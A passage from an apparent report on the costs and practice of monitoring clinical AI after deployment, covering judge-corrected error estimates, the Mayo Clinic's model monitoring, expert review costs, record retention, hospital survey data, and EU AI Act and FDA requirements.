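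The doctors' sample alone would have given an estimate of 6%. But the judge marked errors at a higher rate in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of bad answers. The method therefore lowers the estimate to 5.5%.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with the doctors. If d is the share of the sample on which they disagree and b is the difference between their error rates, the 95% margin of error is roughly

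1.96 × √((d − b²)/n).

If the judge and the doctors disagree on 2.5% of the answers, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the doctors' sample alone. Without the judge, doctors would have to review more than 1,000 answers to get a margin that small. But with a kappa of 0.3, about what the models achieved on patient histories at Penda, the judge and the doctors would disagree on about 7% of the answers, and the margin would be 2.3 points, slightly worse than without the judge. A later version of the method avoids most of this loss by giving a poor judge less weight.

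The correction assumes that the doctors' sample is random. If they reviewed only the answers that the judge had marked as errors, they could find its false alarms but not the errors it missed, so the correction could only lower the estimate. If they reviewed only answers that users had complained about, the estimate would probably be too high. The sample also has to come from the same period and the same versions of the chatbot and the judge.

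Even a perfect correction gives only the error rate that doctors would have found by reviewing all 10,000 answers. The company could apply the same formula to real outcomes by phoning 500 random patients, but it would have to reach nearly all of them, as the Penda trial did. The judge might be of little use for this, because a verdict on the notes probably does little to predict who will recover. At Penda, doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better.

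## What a monitoring programme takes in staff, data and money

Penda's researchers learned what happened to nearly all their patients because trial funding paid for assistants who kept phoning the patients. Most organisations have to find the staff and money for this follow-up within their ordinary budget, every year, for every AI system they run.

Little has been published on what monitoring costs. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs. Some published figures come from three hospitals in Taiwan, where AI drafts nurses' end-of-shift handover notes. The system cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month to run and saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours of nurses' time. Nurses still had to check and correct each note, and the study did not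 measure the cost of monitoring.

### Two short checks a week at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses a model called Control Tower to predict which hospital patients need palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how a team spent six months building a web application to monitor the model. By July 2023 the team had used the application for two years. The application shows changes in the model's risk scores and its 126 inputs, how much data is missing, and how many predictions the model makes each day (about 80,000 on average).

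Four people took turns monitoring the model, a month at a time. Whoever was on duty checked the application every Monday and Thursday, which took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. These checks add up to 9 to 17 hours a year. Investigating and repairing faults took extra time, for which the paper gives no total.

Most of the faults were in the databases and other software around the model, such as an unexpected server restart and an expired security certificate. One was harder to notice: troponin tests, which can reveal heart damage, were gradually disappearing from the model's inputs because the laboratory had adopted a new code for them. The team linked the new code to the old input. Checks like these need no outcome data and are clearly worth a few minutes of staff time.

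The application did not compare predictions with what happened to patients. The team had planned to record which patients later received palliative care, but this needed a separate data pipeline, which the team could not finish before a clinical trial of the model began. The team then took on other tasks and monitored the risk scores instead. The trial did test the model's effect on care, but it ended in 2022. Mayo probably had the outcomes in its own records, so a small hospital that needs another organisation's data is likely to find tracking outcomes even harder.

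Risk scores are a poor substitute for outcomes. Faust and colleagues report that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they consider practically unimportant. If they mean percentage points, the average rose by about 3.7 points in two years, which could be a lot for a model that gives most patients a risk near zero. The scores alone can't show whether more patients needed palliative care or the model had started to overestimate the need. Outcomes would have needed careful interpretation too, because palliative care staff saw the scores and may have offered care in response.

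### Where the money goes

Storage is usually the cheapest part. Mayo's performance figures took up almost no space, and the patient data behind them came to gigabytes a day. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a hospital that stores five gigabytes a day would pay about $37 a month to keep a full year's data. Computing can be a bigger problem. Mayo wanted to update each patient's score whenever a new laboratory result arrived, but this strained its systems too much, so it switched to updates every four hours.

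Linking outputs to outcomes takes a lot of work before it produces any labels. *AI Monitoring*, which draws on a group of health-system leaders convened by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, calls this work resource-intensive. It also reports that most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding to monitor AI comprehensively, and that most organisations rely on manual audits.

If another organisation holds the outcome data, someone must also negotiate access to it. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that a company may be unable to share activity logs because it lacks people's consent or has promised its business customers privacy. One participant in the NIST workshops said an organisation can take months to approve a study internally, even one exempt from the usual rules for research on people. Most of this work and delay comes at the start, and once the link works, each further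 label takes little effort.

Analysis requires people who understand both the statistics and the work the AI is supposed to help with. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the accepted threshold, but most patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. The problem was discovered only because an oversight committee asked how often the alerts were right. Participants in the NIST workshops reported difficulty hiring such people, and one warned that an organisation without enough of them could become overconfident.

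Even experts can disagree about when to act. Faust and colleagues note that one analyst may ignore a 5% shift in an input while another wants to respond at once. Their team settled such disagreements by email.

The cost of acting on alarms is the hardest to budget for. UW Health in Wisconsin uses AI to write notes from recordings of appointments. Wang and Wang report that after a change to a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in these notes fell from 79% to 35%. Monitoring detected the decline, but staff then had to redesign the template, run extra training and change how they introduced new users to the tool. At Mayo, technical faults that IT staff normally repaired the same day took up to a week during the pandemic, when the hospital had furloughed some of them.

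Switching a system off also takes work. In a survey of British hospitals that had lost access to an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, staff described a logistical burden, though only 21% of those asked replied.

### Ten full-time experts, or a fifth of one

Expert review is often the largest cost, and it grows with every output reviewed. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a year, and an expert needs ten minutes to establish the right answer for each:

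100,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 16,700 hours.

Reviewing every case would take ten full-time experts, each working about 1,700 hours a year. Reviewing a random 2% would take 333 hours, or a fifth of one expert's year.

Staff can probably review a simple case in about ten minutes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* projects that a clinic following 600 patients with ordinary implanted heart monitors would spend 956 hours a year reviewing 5,078 alerts that needed no action, or about 11 minutes and $10 per alert. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* cites data showing that staff resolved 88% of cancer patients' symptom alerts within ten minutes. Reading a complicated hospital record or settling a disagreement between two doctors can take much longer.

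The table uses the heart clinic's labour cost of about $53 an hour. Its last column assumes that 2% of outputs concern real cases and that the system catches 90% of them.

| Share reviewed | Hours a year | Full-time staff | Cost | Plausible range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16,700 | 10 | $880,000 | 89% to 91% |
| 10% | 1,670 | 1 | $88,000 | 85% to 93% |
| 2% | 333 | 0.2 | $18,000 | 77% to 96% |

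Reviewing every case costs 50 times as much as reviewing the 2% sample and gives a much narrower range of estimates. The small sample contains only about 40 real cases, enough to detect a collapse in sensitivity but not a moderate decline. A specialist would cost more than $53 an hour, and having two specialists review each case would at least double the cost.

Language models might make review cheaper. The FDA's contract to test a "jury" of models on radiology reports is worth $1.29 million, according to Pennic, or $1.29 for each of its million exams, while ten minutes of staff time at the heart clinic's rate costs almost $9. But the contract pays for developing and testing a method, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of running one, and people would still have to check some of the models' results.

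### Keeping personal records until the outcome arrives

To match an output with a later outcome, an organisation must be able to tell whom the output concerned. The longer the label delay, the more personal records it has to keep:

records waiting = outputs per year × label delay in years.

At 100,000 outputs a year, a programme holds about 1,900 unchecked records at any time if the delay is one week, and 200,000 if it is two years. A break-in may make public the scans, finances or conversations of that many people, most of whom gain nothing from the check.

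An organisation can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and keeping the list that links them in a separate system, so that anyone who steals the log gets no names. But Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that the times and details of activity can identify a user even when the code reveals nothing.

Another option is to delete the input early and keep only the output, the model version and the code. The organisation can still calculate its error rate, but engineers can't check the input behind a wrong output. Keeping the inputs for a random 2% of outputs would let them do this for only about one error in 50. Where mistakes can kill people, the case for keeping all the inputs until the outcomes arrive is strong, but the organisation should then budget for protecting them as well as storing them.

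### How many hospitals check their models

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic patient records, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government analysis of a national survey. Among those hospitals:

| Type of check | At least some models | Most or all models |
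|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's or health system's own data. But the published results do not show what each hospital did. A hospital that compared every prediction with the outcome and one that looked at a dashboard twice a year could both have answered yes. Mayo's application would presumably count as monitoring, although it used no outcomes.

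Another 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about half of hospitals responded. The analysts weighted the answers to allow for this, but if hospitals that monitor their AI were more likely to reply, the true shares that do so would be lower.

Three-quarters of the hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four groups. IHI describes organisations that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. That makes sense because each has different expertise, but one of them still needs the authority to stop the model. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum" in which monitoring was fragmented and undervalued.

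The work is also growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals with any AI used it for about nine of the 16 purposes the survey listed. If each of the nine needed the 333-hour review from the earlier example, a hospital would need about 3,000 hours of expert time a year, or almost two full-time experts.

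### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring systems and many medical devices, but it does not require comparing their outputs with outcomes after every event.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These are software events, such as a search or an error, rather than the real-world outcomes that the system's outputs concern, such as loan defaults or illnesses. For remote face recognition, the log must show when the system was used, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. It does not have to include images that produced no match, so a police force could meet this minimum and still have no way of finding the people its cameras missed.

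Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to the maker's instructions and, where relevant, to pass information back to the maker. They must also keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Many outcomes take longer than six months to appear. A bank that deleted its logs after six months would lose them before it could count any of the loans they covered as good, and a breast-screening programme would lose them long before most interval cancers appeared.

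Article 72 requires makers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, with effort proportionate to the risks. The data can come from users or other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police. The article sets no minimum coverage or sample size, so a maker that analysed complaints and a yearly sample of outcomes could plausibly argue that it complied.

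The EU AI Act's requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation planning a programme should check which date now applies to its system.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the draft Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It estimated that human oversight would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These figures predate the final text and do not include a separate cost for finding out what happened after the system was used. The 2% sample in the earlier example would cost about $18,000 a year, well above the estimate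 for oversight, so an organisation that budgeted only for that estimate could not afford even a small programme of expert review.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA has no general rule requiring makers of medical AI to compare outputs with outcomes. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency can order follow-up studies of particular devices. Dolin and colleagues point out that FDA guidance emphasises monitoring software in real use with valid statistical methods, but guidance is not binding. The mammography rules come closer to an outcome check because they require clinics to follow up every positive result.

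Dolin and colleagues took their figure of only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools having a surveillance plan from a 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues. The reviewers read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of those summaries, 62 contained a prospective study for surveillance after launch, which collects new data as people use the device.

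A plan alone did not count as such a study, so some of the other 630 makers may have had plans. Others may have monitored their devices without mentioning it in the summary. The 9% is therefore good evidence that the public documents rarely describe surveillance, but it doesn't measure how many makers carry it out.

Evidence of benefit to patients is even rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials that used a different product name, but only a great many missed trials would change the conclusion.

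The FDA is paying ECRI, an American healthcare safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use, under a contract ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work as helping to develop a way to evaluate devices over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable, contract value or names.

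It is too early to know whether the project will compare outputs with outcomes or how many outputs it will cover. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. Like other incident reports, these can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Who pays

Taxpayers fund the observations behind hurricane forecasts and ShakeAlert, and bank supervisors can require banks to test their trading models at their own expense. Nobody has a comparable duty to pay for tracking the outcomes of most medical AI. Participants in the NIST workshops said makers have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. A hospital may be reluctant to pay to check a product it has already bought, especially when much of the benefit goes to the maker and other hospitals.

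Leaving each hospital to do its own checks also wastes effort. If 500 hospitals each spent 333 hours a year reviewing outputs from the same product, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, the work of nearly 100 full-time experts. By pooling their samples, the hospitals could measure the product's average accuracy with a small fraction of that work. They would still need some local checks, because an average can hide a hospital where the model fails. One hospital's alarm threshold also may not suit another, as with Epic's sepsis model.

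Public money is going into shared methods through the ECRI contract and PRECISE-AI, but hospitals will still need staff to use them. Staffing will be hardest for small, independent hospitals. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger groups, and Chang and colleagues found that hospitals in groups were also more likely to evaluate their models locally. A hospital that can't spare a fifth of an expert's time could agree to buy a product only if its maker funds an independent sample. It would have more bargaining power if it negotiated alongside other hospitals.
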